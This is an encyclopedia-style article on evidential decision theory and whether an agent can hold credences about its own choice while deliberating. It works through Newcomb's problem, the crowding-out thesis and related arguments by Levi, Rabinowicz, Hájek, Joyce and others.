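# Evidential decision theory and agents that are confident of their own choice before they make it

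## How does evidential decision theory use the agent's credence in its own acts?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two main theories of rational choice under uncertainty. Under EDT, an agent ranks each option by how good it would expect the world to be if it learned that it had taken that option, and chooses the highest. CDT instead ranks options by how much good the agent expects them to cause. The two rankings agree for most everyday choices. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as when one gene causes both a habit and an illness.

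An agent also has opinions about what it will choose, and these can be very firm. A person who has ordered the same lunch every weekday for ten years is almost certain of today's order while still reading the menu. Under EDT, an agent evaluates each option by supposing that it takes that option and working out what else would then be likely. This raises the worry that an agent already sure of its choice cannot properly suppose the alternatives, or learns nothing from the choice it expects. How serious the worry is depends on where the agent's confidence in its own act enters the calculation.

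### The two formulas

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Write P(s) for the agent's credence that some state of the world s obtains, and P(A) for its credence that it will perform the act A, its *act credence*. The conditional probability of s given A is a ratio, which exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, only when P(A) is not zero:

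P(s | A) = P(s and A) / P(A)

EDT uses these conditional probabilities as weights. If u(A, s) is the utility of doing A in state s, the value of A is

V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

An example from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why the weights need to be conditional on the act. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she has fun, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. Studying is therefore worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6. If the weights were the same for both acts, not studying would come out ahead, because she is better off having had fun whether she passes or fails.

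The philosopher Richard Jeffrey calls V(A) the desirability of A in *Decision*, a chapter that restates the framework of his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Others call it news value, because it measures how welcome the news of A would be. Any proposition with nonzero probability can have a news value, even one that nobody chooses, such as "tomorrow will be sunny".

That generality requires the agent to have credences about its own acts. In the older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, an act is a function from states to consequences, and the agent has no credence about which act it will perform. The essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contrasts this with the framework of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, where "I will take the train" is a proposition with a probability, like any other. Philosophers dispute whether a deliberating agent may have such credences,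 but EDT in its standard form assumes them, since P(A) is the denominator of the ratio above.

CDT has several formulations. The simplest, due to the philosopher David Lewis, takes as its states the hypotheses K about everything the agent cannot influence, including how outcomes depend on what it does:

U(A) = Σₖ P(K) · u(A, K)

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) in the same format. The theories treat the effects of an act in the same way, but they differ on the factors outside the agent's influence, K. EDT uses P(K | A), the probability of K given the act A, while CDT uses the unconditional probability P(K).

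### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example for separating the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

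| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be 99% accurate whichever option the agent takes. Then P(full | one box) = 0.99 and P(full | two boxes) = 0.01, and

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

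So the evidential agent takes one box, which it expects to be worth $979,000 more than taking both. The causal agent reasons that the contents are already settled. If p is its credence that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for any value of p.

Lewis held that EDT gets this case wrong, and called its policy one of "managing the news" about things the agent cannot control. Isaacs and Levinstein also think EDT is mistaken, but they doubt that this case proves it. They point out that someone who wants to know how well an act would go has reason to look only at the worlds where the act happens, and P(K | A) is the probability of K in those worlds.

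A similar conflict arises between two people who think alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to confess or stay silent. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess. In the textbook chapter's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. A prisoner who is 80% confident that his partner will make the same choice as him has an expected sentence of 2.4 years if he stays silent and 4 years if he confesses, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. As with one-boxing, the argument for staying silent depends on a correlation between the act and something the act does not cause.

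### Where the act credence drops out

None of these calculations required the probability that the agent would take one box, or stay silent. P(A) is the denominator in the definition of P(s | A), but the numerator, P(s and A), changes in proportion to it, so the ratio stays the same. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in one-boxing has a credence of 0.495 in "one box, and it is full", and 0.495/0.5 is 0.99. If its credence in one-boxing rises to 0.999, its credence in "one box, and it is full" rises to 0.98901, and the ratio is still 0.99. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the same point by leaving the prior probability of one-boxing blank in their model of an evidential agent. The agent one-boxes for every value strictly between 0 and 1.

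CDT depends more than EDT on the agent's credence in its own acts, because it uses the unconditional credence that the box is full. That credence equals 0.01 + 0.98r, where r is the agent's credence that it will one-box. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect the ranking, since both options gain equally as r rises, but in other problems it can. The textbook chapter describes a choice among a red, a green and a transparent box, with the transparent one always holding £100. If a skilled predictor foresaw red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130; if it foresaw green, they hold £90 and £70; if it foresaw transparent, both hold £100. A causal agent that thinks the three predictions equally likely prefers red, but as it grows sure of taking red, it comes to prefer green. For an evidential agent that trusts the predictor completely, red is worth £120, green £70 and transparent £100, and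 growing surer of red changes none of these figures.

The act credence does enter one evidential quantity: how well the agent expects things to go before it learns what it does. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, sets out the rule behind it, which is Jeffrey's. The value of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is the average of their values, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true. Applied to all the options together, this gives the status quo value:

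V(status quo) = Σ P(A) · V(A), summed over the options

An agent with a credence of 0.999 in one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.999 × $990,000 + 0.001 × $11,000 = $989,021. Learning that it one-boxes would therefore raise its expected payoff by only $979. The table compares this agent with one that is undecided and one that is almost sure of taking both boxes.

| Credence in one-boxing | Status quo value | News that it takes one box | News that it takes both | Gap between options |
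|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $20,790 | +$969,210 | −$9,790 | $979,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | +$489,500 | −$489,500 | $979,000 |
| 0.999 | $989,021 | +$979 | −$978,021 | $979,000 |

If an agent has two options and A is the better one, the news value of learning that it will choose A is 1 − P(A) times the gap between the options' values. This news value shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of A, but the last column does not change. Being sure of an act does not affect how it ranks against the other option, which is what an evidential agent bases its choice on.

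Critics of the theory objected that when P(A) reaches 1, V(A) equals the status quo value, so it can seem that awareness of preferring an option "reduces preference to indifference". Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reports the answer Jeffrey (1977) gave in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, that making up its mind changes the agent's status quo and can change its value. When an agent goes from undecided to certain of one-boxing, its status quo value rises from $500,500 to $990,000, so it can consider itself $489,500 better off. Joyce accepts this answer, but it still leaves the agent unable to rank the options it is certain it will not take.

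### Options with little or no probability

Jeffrey's answer has that gap because a conditional probability is a ratio. If P(two boxes) = 0, then P(full | two boxes) is zero divided by zero, so V(two boxes) is undefined and can't be compared with $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares have their evidential agent skip any option with probability zero, so an agent certain of either choice makes that choice, whatever the boxes contain.

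When P(A) is above zero, the ratio is defined, but its value may be odd. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. An agent that almost never passes up $99 should ask what would have to be true for it to take the $1, and the most likely answer may be something strange, such as a man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. The agent may therefore expect to end up rich, given that it takes the $1. A small P(A) does not distort V(A) by itself, as the Newcomb table shows. But when the ordinary ways an act could come about are very improbable, a far-fetched one can account for most of the act's remaining probability.

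### Where the confidence comes from

All the values in the Newcomb table depend on P(full | one box) staying at 0.99 and P(full | two boxes) at 0.01 as the agent becomes more confident of its choice. These probabilities may not stay fixed, depending on how the agent became confident.

Jeffrey gave a general rule for the case where it holds. Suppose something changes the agent's credences in its acts from P(A) to Q(A), and changes nothing about what it expects given each act. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity. The new credence in any state s is then

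Q(s) = Σ Q(A) · P(s | A), summed over the options

This is *Jeffrey conditioning* applied to acts. If the agent's credence in one-boxing rises this way from 0.5 to 0.999, its credence that the box is full rises from 0.5 to 0.989, and V(one box) and V(two boxes) do not change. Jeffrey thinks real deliberation works like this. The agent uses the probabilities of its acts to set its other credences, so the desirability of each act stays constant to the end.

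The reverse probability, of the act given the state, does have to change with the agent's credence in one-boxing. At a credence of 0.5, P(one box | full) is 0.99. At 0.999, it is above 0.9999, and if the box were empty, the predictor would most likely have been wrong. So if the predictor is 99% reliable both given each choice and given each prediction, the agent's credence in one-boxing must be exactly one half. Jeffrey complains that Newcomb problems are ill posed because they supply enough conditional probabilities to fix what the agent thinks it will do. The version used here avoids this problem because it fixes only the accuracy given each choice.

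Now suppose instead that the agent grows confident by learning about a common cause of the act and the state. Jeffrey's example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1950s urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer. In Jeffrey's version carriers have a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer; for everyone else the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. A smoker who believes all this, and puts the chance of carrying the gene at 0.3, has a credence of 0.62 in continuing. The smoker's credence in continuing could rise to 0.9 by either route:

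| | Credence in continuing | P(cancer if continues) | P(cancer if quits) | Higher news value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.093 | 0.025 | Quitting |
| After a shift in the act credence alone | 0.90 | 0.093 | 0.025 | Quitting |
| After learning that the gene is present | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Continuing |

The last two rows have the same act credence and opposite rankings. Once the smoker knows whether they have the gene, smoking carries no further information about cancer. The gene *screens off* smoking from cancer: P(cancer | smoking and gene) = P(cancer | gene), and likewise for people without it. Only the pleasure of smoking then separates the options. According to the tickle defence of EDT, which starts from this observation, an agent aware of its own motives already has the evidence its act would give.

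Jeffrey applies the same treatment to Newcomb's problem. The choice and the prediction are like separate draws from one urn, which holds "one box" and "two boxes" tickets in an unknown proportion. At first every proportion is equally likely, so the credence in one-boxing is ½, P(full | one box) is ⅔ and P(full | two boxes) is ⅓. If the agent comes to think, as it deliberates, that nearly all the tickets say "one box", it becomes nearly sure that it will one-box and that the box is full *whichever ticket it draws*. One-boxing has the higher value only while the two conditional probabilities differ by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. Jeffrey works through the case where the agent grows confident of two-boxing, but the arithmetic is the same when it grows confident of one-boxing. When the credence in one-boxing reaches 998/999, the conditional probabilities are 0.999 and 0.998,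 and both options are worth $999,000. If the agent becomes any more confident in this way, it prefers two boxes.

An evidential agent that is about 99.9% sure of one-boxing may favour it by $979,000 or not at all, depending on how the predictor works, which Nozick leaves open. The probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 still hold despite the agent's confidence if the predictor's record is just as good for people who were sure of themselves and then did the opposite, but not if the predictor merely reads an inclination that the agent can also notice. Jeffrey went further and concluded that a Newcomb agent only discovers which way it was already inclined and does not decide anything. Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that such cases had earlier convinced Jeffrey that the best act is not always the one with the highest conditional expected utility.

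Several questions remain open. It is unclear whether an agent that is still deliberating is entitled to credences about its own choice and, if so, how those credences could come close to 1 before it has chosen. It is also unclear how to treat options with probability zero, and what to infer from an act that the agent was almost sure it would never perform. The correlations that support one-boxing and cooperation may also disappear for an agent that watches its own reasoning closely or already knows its own policy.

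## Can a deliberating agent have credences about its own choice?

A diner choosing between red and white wine can put a rough probability on what her friend will order. Some philosophers think that she cannot do the same for her own order while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had defended a version of it in 1977, remarking that probably anyone would find it absurd to have "subjective probabilities for things which are under his control". Itzhak Gilboa and Huw Price have also argued for versions of it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) quotes Spohn's remark and replies that he does not find this absurd.

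The dispute matters for EDT because EDT uses the conditional probability P(s | A), which is defined as P(s & A) / P(A). If a deliberating agent has no credence P(A) in its own act, the ratio has no denominator. The agent also could not be 99.9% sure of one-boxing while it was still deciding.

### What exactly the thesis rules out

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, an agent that is choosing among some options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all. Only the weak thesis therefore allows the agent to be 99.9% sure of its choice.

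Defenders also disagree about what is wrong with act credences. Spohn thinks it makes no sense to ascribe them to someone who is choosing. Hájek takes his main target to be the claim that they are irrational. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He does not find them impossible or incoherent, but he thinks an agent should not use them to calculate expected values. Price later suggested a still milder view in a 2015 talk that Hájek describes. On this view, a deliberating agent may have credences about its choice, but they are "muted" and do not guide the decision.

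Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice at hand. On Levi's view, an agent can predict its own future choices just as it predicts other people's. The diner may therefore be 70% confident at noon that she will order red at seven. When she opens the wine list at seven, she must give up that credence, and once she has decided, she can be certain of what she will order.

### Bets on one's own act

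Spohn's first argument starts from the idea that betting reveals degrees of belief. A bet has a price C and pays a stake S if a given proposition is true. If an agent would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, then C/S is its *betting rate*, which on this approach is also its credence in the proposition. Someone who regards $90 as the fair price for a bet paying $200 has a credence of 0.45.

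Rabinowicz gives an example in which an agent's willingness to bet on its own act doesn't measure its credence that it will do it. Suppose the agent prefers B to A by 4 units, and a bookmaker offers it a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. Winning the bet would gain it 5, which is more than the 4 it would lose by doing A instead of B, so it buys the bet and does A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the price is still two thirds of the payout, but the net gain is only 2, so the agent turns the bet down and does B. If it had been comparing the odds with a credence in A, it would have accepted both bets or rejected both.

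The argument is then:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is its fair betting rate on it.
2. Whether an agent takes a bet on its own current act depends on the net gain, not on the ratio of price to stake.
3. So the agent has no fair betting rate for the act.
4. So it has no credence that it will perform the act.

Rabinowicz first questions premise 2. Betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it, and an agent that feared it might buy the bet and then do B anyway would care about losing the 10. To be sure of winning, it must be certain that it will do whatever is best. But if it is certain of this and can work out what is best, it is certain of its choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

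He then repairs the argument by assuming only that the offer of a bet makes the act more likely. The agent's response to the offer then can't measure the credence she had before it. But the repaired argument would also rule out credences about what someone will do next week, which Levi allows, because an offer to bet on those acts makes them more likely too. Hájek gives an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake. This doesn't show that he had no opinion about falling asleep before the bet came up. Rabinowicz and Hájek both conclude that premise 1 is false, because betting rates and credences differ when a bet interferes with what it is about.

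Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not change the credence. The agent promises to trade a bet on A at a fixed price, and the other party decides whether the agent buys or sells. As long as the agent has no idea which it will be, the promise gives it no new motive to do A or to avoid it. If it judges the promise by the worse of the two cases, it accepts only when the price equals P(A) times the stake. With a credence of 0.7 and a stake of 10, it accepts a price of 7. It refuses a price of 6, because it would expect to lose 1 if it had to sell. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely so ignorant of what the other party wants, so the method has little practical use. But it gives an act credence some connection to betting, which Spohn's argument was supposed to rule out.

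### Levi's vacuity argument

Levi also uses bets, but he is after a different conclusion. Suppose option a is worth 10 and option b is worth 6, and the agent can buy a bet at price P that pays 5 if it chooses a. It now has four combinations to choose from:

| | Buys the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a | 15 − P | 10 |
| Chooses b | 6 − P | 6 |

At any price below 5, the best combination is to buy the bet and choose a. The agent will therefore pay up to the full stake, which makes its betting rate for a equal to 1. If betting rates are credences, it is already certain that it will choose a. Levi draws out the consequences:

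1. An agent whose credences in its options are its fair betting rates is certain that it will choose rationally.
2. An option that the agent is certain it will not choose is not available to it.
3. So every option available to the agent is a rational one.
4. But then the principles of rational choice never rule anything out, and they apply only vacuously.
5. To avoid this, a deliberating agent should not have such credences.

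Rabinowicz objects that the agent's willingness to buy the bet and choose a does not show that it would buy the bet considered on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi replies that his case leaves no room for such doubt, because buying the bet and choosing a is one of the agent's options, and an agent can't regard something as an option unless it believes it will do it if it chooses to. If the agent had to consider the bet on its own, it would no longer be deliberating about a and b, only predicting its choice.

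This reply justifies the betting rate of 1, but it also implies that the rate is a poor guide to what the agent believes. The agent pays the full stake because it can make sure of winning by choosing a, however likely it previously thought that choice was. Levi accepts that a betting rate for an act under deliberation does not reveal a degree of belief, and says that his argument always depended on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide. Someone who rejects that assumption, as Rabinowicz does, can allow the agent to be 80% confident of choosing a.

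Hájek also makes two objections to the argument that do not involve bets. First, an agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, because it is often deliberating to find that out. If Levi means an ideal reasoner who sees the answer at once, Hájek says, then the agent's rationality, not its credence about its choice, leaves no room for deliberation. Second, Hájek distinguishes two senses of "available". Levi calls an option available if the agent's beliefs do not rule out its being chosen. In the ordinary sense, an option is available if the agent is able to take it, so a diner who is certain that she will order the red can still order the white. If "available" has its ordinary sense, premise 2 is false, and an agent can be very sure of its choice without losing any options.

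### Can an option be both open and predictable?

Many people find the thesis attractive for reasons that have more to do with freedom than with betting. Jennie Louise sets out one such argument in a 2009 paper, though she does not explicitly endorse it:

1. To deliberate about what to do, one has to assume that one is an agent who can act for reasons.
2. To predict what one will do, one has to regard oneself as an object moved by causes outside one's control.
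3. So anyone who does both at once makes contradictory assumptions.

Hájek rejects premise 2. People regularly predict their friends' choices while still thinking of them as agents, and they often do it by imagining themselves in the friend's position. Price had argued that an agent has no evidence, from its own point of view, about what it will choose. Hájek replies that the agent usually has more evidence than anyone else, because it knows what it chose in similar situations and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Price's view would prevent only the agent from using evidence about its choice, even though the agent usually has the best evidence.

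In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft from April 2026, Hieronymi (2026) discusses the idea that the future must be "open" to someone who is making a decision, and argues that an open future is one that depends on the decision, which is compatible with certainty. An outcome can be uncertain without depending on a decision. For example, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does, so there is nothing for her to decide. Someone can also be certain of an outcome that does depend on her decision, because she is certain how she will decide.

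An opponent will say that such a person is certain only because she has already made up her mind, so Hieronymi looks for cases where the certainty has another source. In one, a woman completely trusts the judgement of her best friend, who is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman believes that she will adopt, but she has not decided to, because she does not yet see the reasons that will persuade her. In a more fanciful case, a man pays neuroscientists to ensure that he decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One morning he looks at the weather and decides to stay on the couch. He remains confident that the scientists will change his mind, and at 7:30 he thinks he may as well go.

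Neither person has to forget the prediction in order to decide. The woman may even become surer of it as she deliberates, because she begins to see how well her friend knows her. If these cases are coherent, then the weak thesis is false as well as the strong one. But the cases are compatible with one motivation for the thesis, that a prediction can't take the place of a decision. The man can be certain that he will decide to walk and still have to decide, and he will do so because of what he thinks of walking.

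Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position. She thinks wine is too easy a case and that the difficulty arises when an act is hard to carry through. Her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a person who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train. But if she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence.

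Vavova compares this with a marathon that allots places by lottery, where the runner has a 30% chance of getting in. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both races. But the runner would be mistaken to view them the same way, because it is up to her whether she gives up, but not whether she wins a place. She should still consider her track record, just as a smoker should consider how hard it is to quit, since a smoker who ignores this may go about quitting badly. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She does not settle how credences should reflect this. The runner might be more confident of success than the statistics suggest, or she might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than lottery odds. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also opposes a blanket ban on self-prediction, but holds that the standards for an ideally rational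 and strong-willed person still have some authority over people who predict they will fall short of them.

On Vavova's account, the complication grows with the difficulty of the act. Taking one box instead of two requires no willpower, so her view gives little reason to deny that an agent in Newcomb's problem can have credences about its own choice.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn told Rabinowicz that the strong thesis gets its plausibility from a simpler argument. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Act probabilities therefore play no role in decisions, and a model of decision-making should leave them out.

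Rabinowicz answers that a useless credence can still be harmless. An agent that had one before it began deliberating needs a reason to give it up, and it learns nothing when it begins that discredits its earlier evidence. He also thinks that act credences can be useful. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option that it will probably not take. And in some problems its credences affect its inclinations. In Death in Damascus, a man can escape Death only by being in the city where Death does not expect him, and Death predicts people well. The more he leans towards one city, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting there, and the better the other city looks. Spohn responds that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation unfolds over time, so it need not represent any of this.

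There are also cases where act credences affect the values of the options. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses one that Andy Egan devised as a counterexample to CDT. An assassin has a gun aimed at a bad king. Some people have a brain lesion that tends to give them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. In the assassin's population, 30% have the lesion. Of these, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the others. Killing the king is worth 10, missing him −10, and refraining 0.

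At the start, the assassin's credence in shooting is 0.28, and CDT values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But if she prefers to shoot and expects to act on her preferences, her credence in shooting should be higher than 0.28. Since shooting is evidence of the lesion, her credence in the lesion should then be higher too. The table shows what happens as she grows more confident of shooting, if her credence in the lesion stays at 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she does not.

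| Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting under CDT | Value of shooting under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | −3.75 | −5 |

Joyce concludes that a causal agent shouldn't act on the initial figure of 4, because it depends on her thinking that she probably won't shoot. An evidential agent, who uses the fixed 0.75, values shooting at −5 in every row and refrains. Spohn's claim that act credences play no role is therefore closer to the truth for EDT than for CDT, even though Jeffrey's version of EDT is the one whose formula includes them.

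Hájek points out that act credences are also used outside individual choice. In game theory, the standard account of a correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate using a signal, assumes that everyone knows the probability of every player's acts, including their own. Levi takes this as a reason to be suspicious of correlated equilibrium.

### Evidential autonomy and transparency

James Joyce attacked Levi's thesis in 2002, but he conceded much of what Spohn says about why act credences are useless. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) collects the relevant passages. Joyce agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He defends act credences because he thinks they help to cause actions, though not to justify them.

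In Joyce's model, which owes much to the philosopher David Velleman, an agent starts out with some confidence that she will decide on A. Her confidence rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and when she becomes certain, she has made her decision. Normally it would be wishful thinking to become more confident of something because it looked attractive. Joyce thinks this case is different because beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If the agent knows that believing "I will decide on A" would make it true, and that believing the opposite would make the opposite true, then adopting either belief gives her evidence for it.

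In 2007 Joyce named a principle that fits this model. Under the *Evidential Autonomy Thesis*, a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. The thesis covers only acts that she is currently deliberating about and believes depend on her decision alone. A diner who has ordered red wine on 95 of her last 100 visits may therefore ignore that record when deciding what to order, but her friend may not ignore it when predicting her choice.

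Liu and Price argue that this restates the crowding-out thesis. They compare Joyce with Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s. Ramsey held that whether I will do something I am now considering is not an intellectual problem, because I can make it true or false. On his view, I form an intention first, and any belief about what I will do comes afterwards. Joyce treats the intention as involving a special sort of belief. On both accounts, deliberation produces a mental state about the act. This state can be stronger or weaker, and past evidence does not determine how strong it should be. Levi denies that an agent can predict her choice from ordinary evidence while making it, and Joyce, as Liu and Price read him, does not really disagree. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly about what to call a belief.

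In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) trace the point on which everyone agrees to what philosophers call *transparency*, drawing on Richard Moran's account. A woman who is asked whether she believes that it is raining thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, when asked what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what would be best to do, while other people have to answer from evidence about her. Liu and Price give the example of a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. To a guest who is still making up his mind, the second question repeats the first.

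Liu and Price go further than Joyce. Joyce holds that the agent *may* ignore the evidence about her choice, whereas Liu and Price hold that she stops treating the question as one for evidence at all. They accept that one could define "agent" so that their thesis fails. The guest's phone might predict his order from his past purchases, and one could count the guest and phone together as a single agent with a credence about whether he will order toast. But the phone does not take responsibility for the choice, and Liu and Price prefer to reserve the word "agent" for whatever does.

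Liu and Price are probably right that much of the dispute is verbal, but Hieronymi's cases suggest that some of it is not. Liu and Price can say that the woman who trusts her friend has a record of an earlier belief, which her deliberation has disabled. But Hieronymi notes that she might already be making some plans based on the prediction. If it guides her planning while she is still deciding, it is functioning as a belief, and she got it from ordinary testimony. Ratoff (2024) goes further, arguing that intentions are beliefs about what one will do, and that practical reasoning consists in predicting one's own acts from evidence alone. If so, deliberation could not crowd out prediction, because it would be a kind of prediction.

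### What EDT can do without

If the strong thesis is true and a deliberating agent has no act credences, EDT is unusable if P(s | A) can only be defined as the ratio P(s & A)/P(A). Rabinowicz describes a way out, which Spohn himself had suggested in 1978, where the agent has probabilities *conditional on* its acts but none for the acts themselves. Ramsey had already held that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent needs only the probability of a full box given each choice, which is 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. Rabinowicz requires that it be possible in principle to fill in the missing act probabilities so that the ratio formula holds. These two figures meet that condition, since any credence in one-boxing strictly between 0 and 1 would do.

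Levi rejects Jeffrey's framework because it gives every proposition a probability, but he keeps the rule of evaluating options by the probabilities of consequences given each option. This rule gives options the same values as Jeffrey's theory does, so someone who adopts the strong thesis can still rank options evidentially.

If a deliberating agent has no credences about its own acts, part of Jeffrey's theory would have to be weakened, because it derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences among all propositions, including those about its acts. By 1996 Jeffrey was willing to allow gaps in these probabilities. The value of the status quo would also be undefined during deliberation, since it is an average of the acts' values weighted by the agent's credences in them, but EDT can rank the options without it.

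A gap in the agent's act credences also creates gaps elsewhere. If an event E is correlated with an act A, then the probability of E fixes the probability of A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

An agent that is 79.4% confident that the opaque box is full must therefore have a credence of (0.794 − 0.01)/0.98 = 0.8 in one-boxing. If it can't have that credence about its own choice, it can't be 79.4% confident about the box either, even though the predictor filled the box or left it empty long ago. Hájek gives another example. He is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that she will worry until he has made his choice.

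Liu and Price think that such gaps are commonplace. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and she does not have a new one yet. The comparison makes the gaps seem less peculiar, though it doesn't show that deliberation has to produce them. The gaps are a bigger problem for CDT, which relies on unconditional credences, than for EDT. For example, the assassin can't work out the causal value of shooting without a credence that she has the lesion, and having the lesion is correlated with her choice.

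Levi also objects, much as Jeffrey did, that Newcomb's problem fixes the agent's credences about its own choice, and concludes that it is not a proper decision problem. He interprets the predictor's reliability as a high probability of each *choice* given the matching *prediction*, so an evidential agent would also need unconditional probabilities for the predictions. The objection does not apply to the version used here, which specifies only the predictor's accuracy given each choice.

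So EDT can survive the strong thesis, and the arguments for that thesis are not convincing. The betting and vacuity arguments both depend on equating credences with betting rates. Act credences don't affect how an evidential agent ranks its options, but that is no reason to think it has none. Transparency may explain why people don't usually consult their track record when deciding, but it doesn't stop them from believing a friend who has consulted it. An evidential agent can therefore be 99.9% sure that it will one-box before it has decided, which the weak thesis also allows. Under the weak thesis, an option still under consideration never has probability zero, so the ratio that gives its value always exists. But Hieronymi's cases imply that an agent may be certain it will take one box while it is still free to take both, and the value of taking both is then undefined.

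## How could an evidential agent be nearly certain before it chooses?

An agent might become confident of its own choice by working out what its decision theory recommends, studying its own program, or looking at what it did in similar situations. Each method requires a different kind of self-knowledge. An agent that becomes confident in either of the first two ways may already have made its choice.

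### Working it out from the theory

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it follows EDT, cares only about money, and considers the predictor 99% accurate whichever option it takes. Anyone with this information, including the agent, could work out that the agent will take one box. More generally, Isaacs and Levinstein state in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that if an agent is certain of its credences, utilities and available acts, and certain which acts are rational for any such combination, then coherence requires it to be certain which of its own acts are rational.

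To predict its choice, the agent must also assume that it will do what it judges rational, without slips or weakness of will. It must also rank one option above all the others. Levi notes that someone who likes a and b equally, and c less, can be sure only of choosing a or b. The agent doesn't have to be certain of any of these premises. If it is 99.95% sure that it ranks one-boxing first, and 99.95% sure that it will act on its ranking, it should be at least 99.9% sure of one-boxing, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 0.1%.

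EDT doesn't require an agent to reason this way. The formula uses the agent's credences and utilities, but the agent doesn't have to believe that it follows the formula. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about game theory. Theorists often assume common knowledge that every player is rational, and a player who knows this about herself can rule out some of her own options in advance. He thinks game theory would lose little if each player believed only that the others were rational.

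### Knowing the program

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss agents that are part of the world they reason about. If such an agent is a deterministic program, its action on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the hundredth digit of pi. An ideal Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code and its input, it already knows its action. It doesn't need to know that it follows EDT or examine its own preferences.

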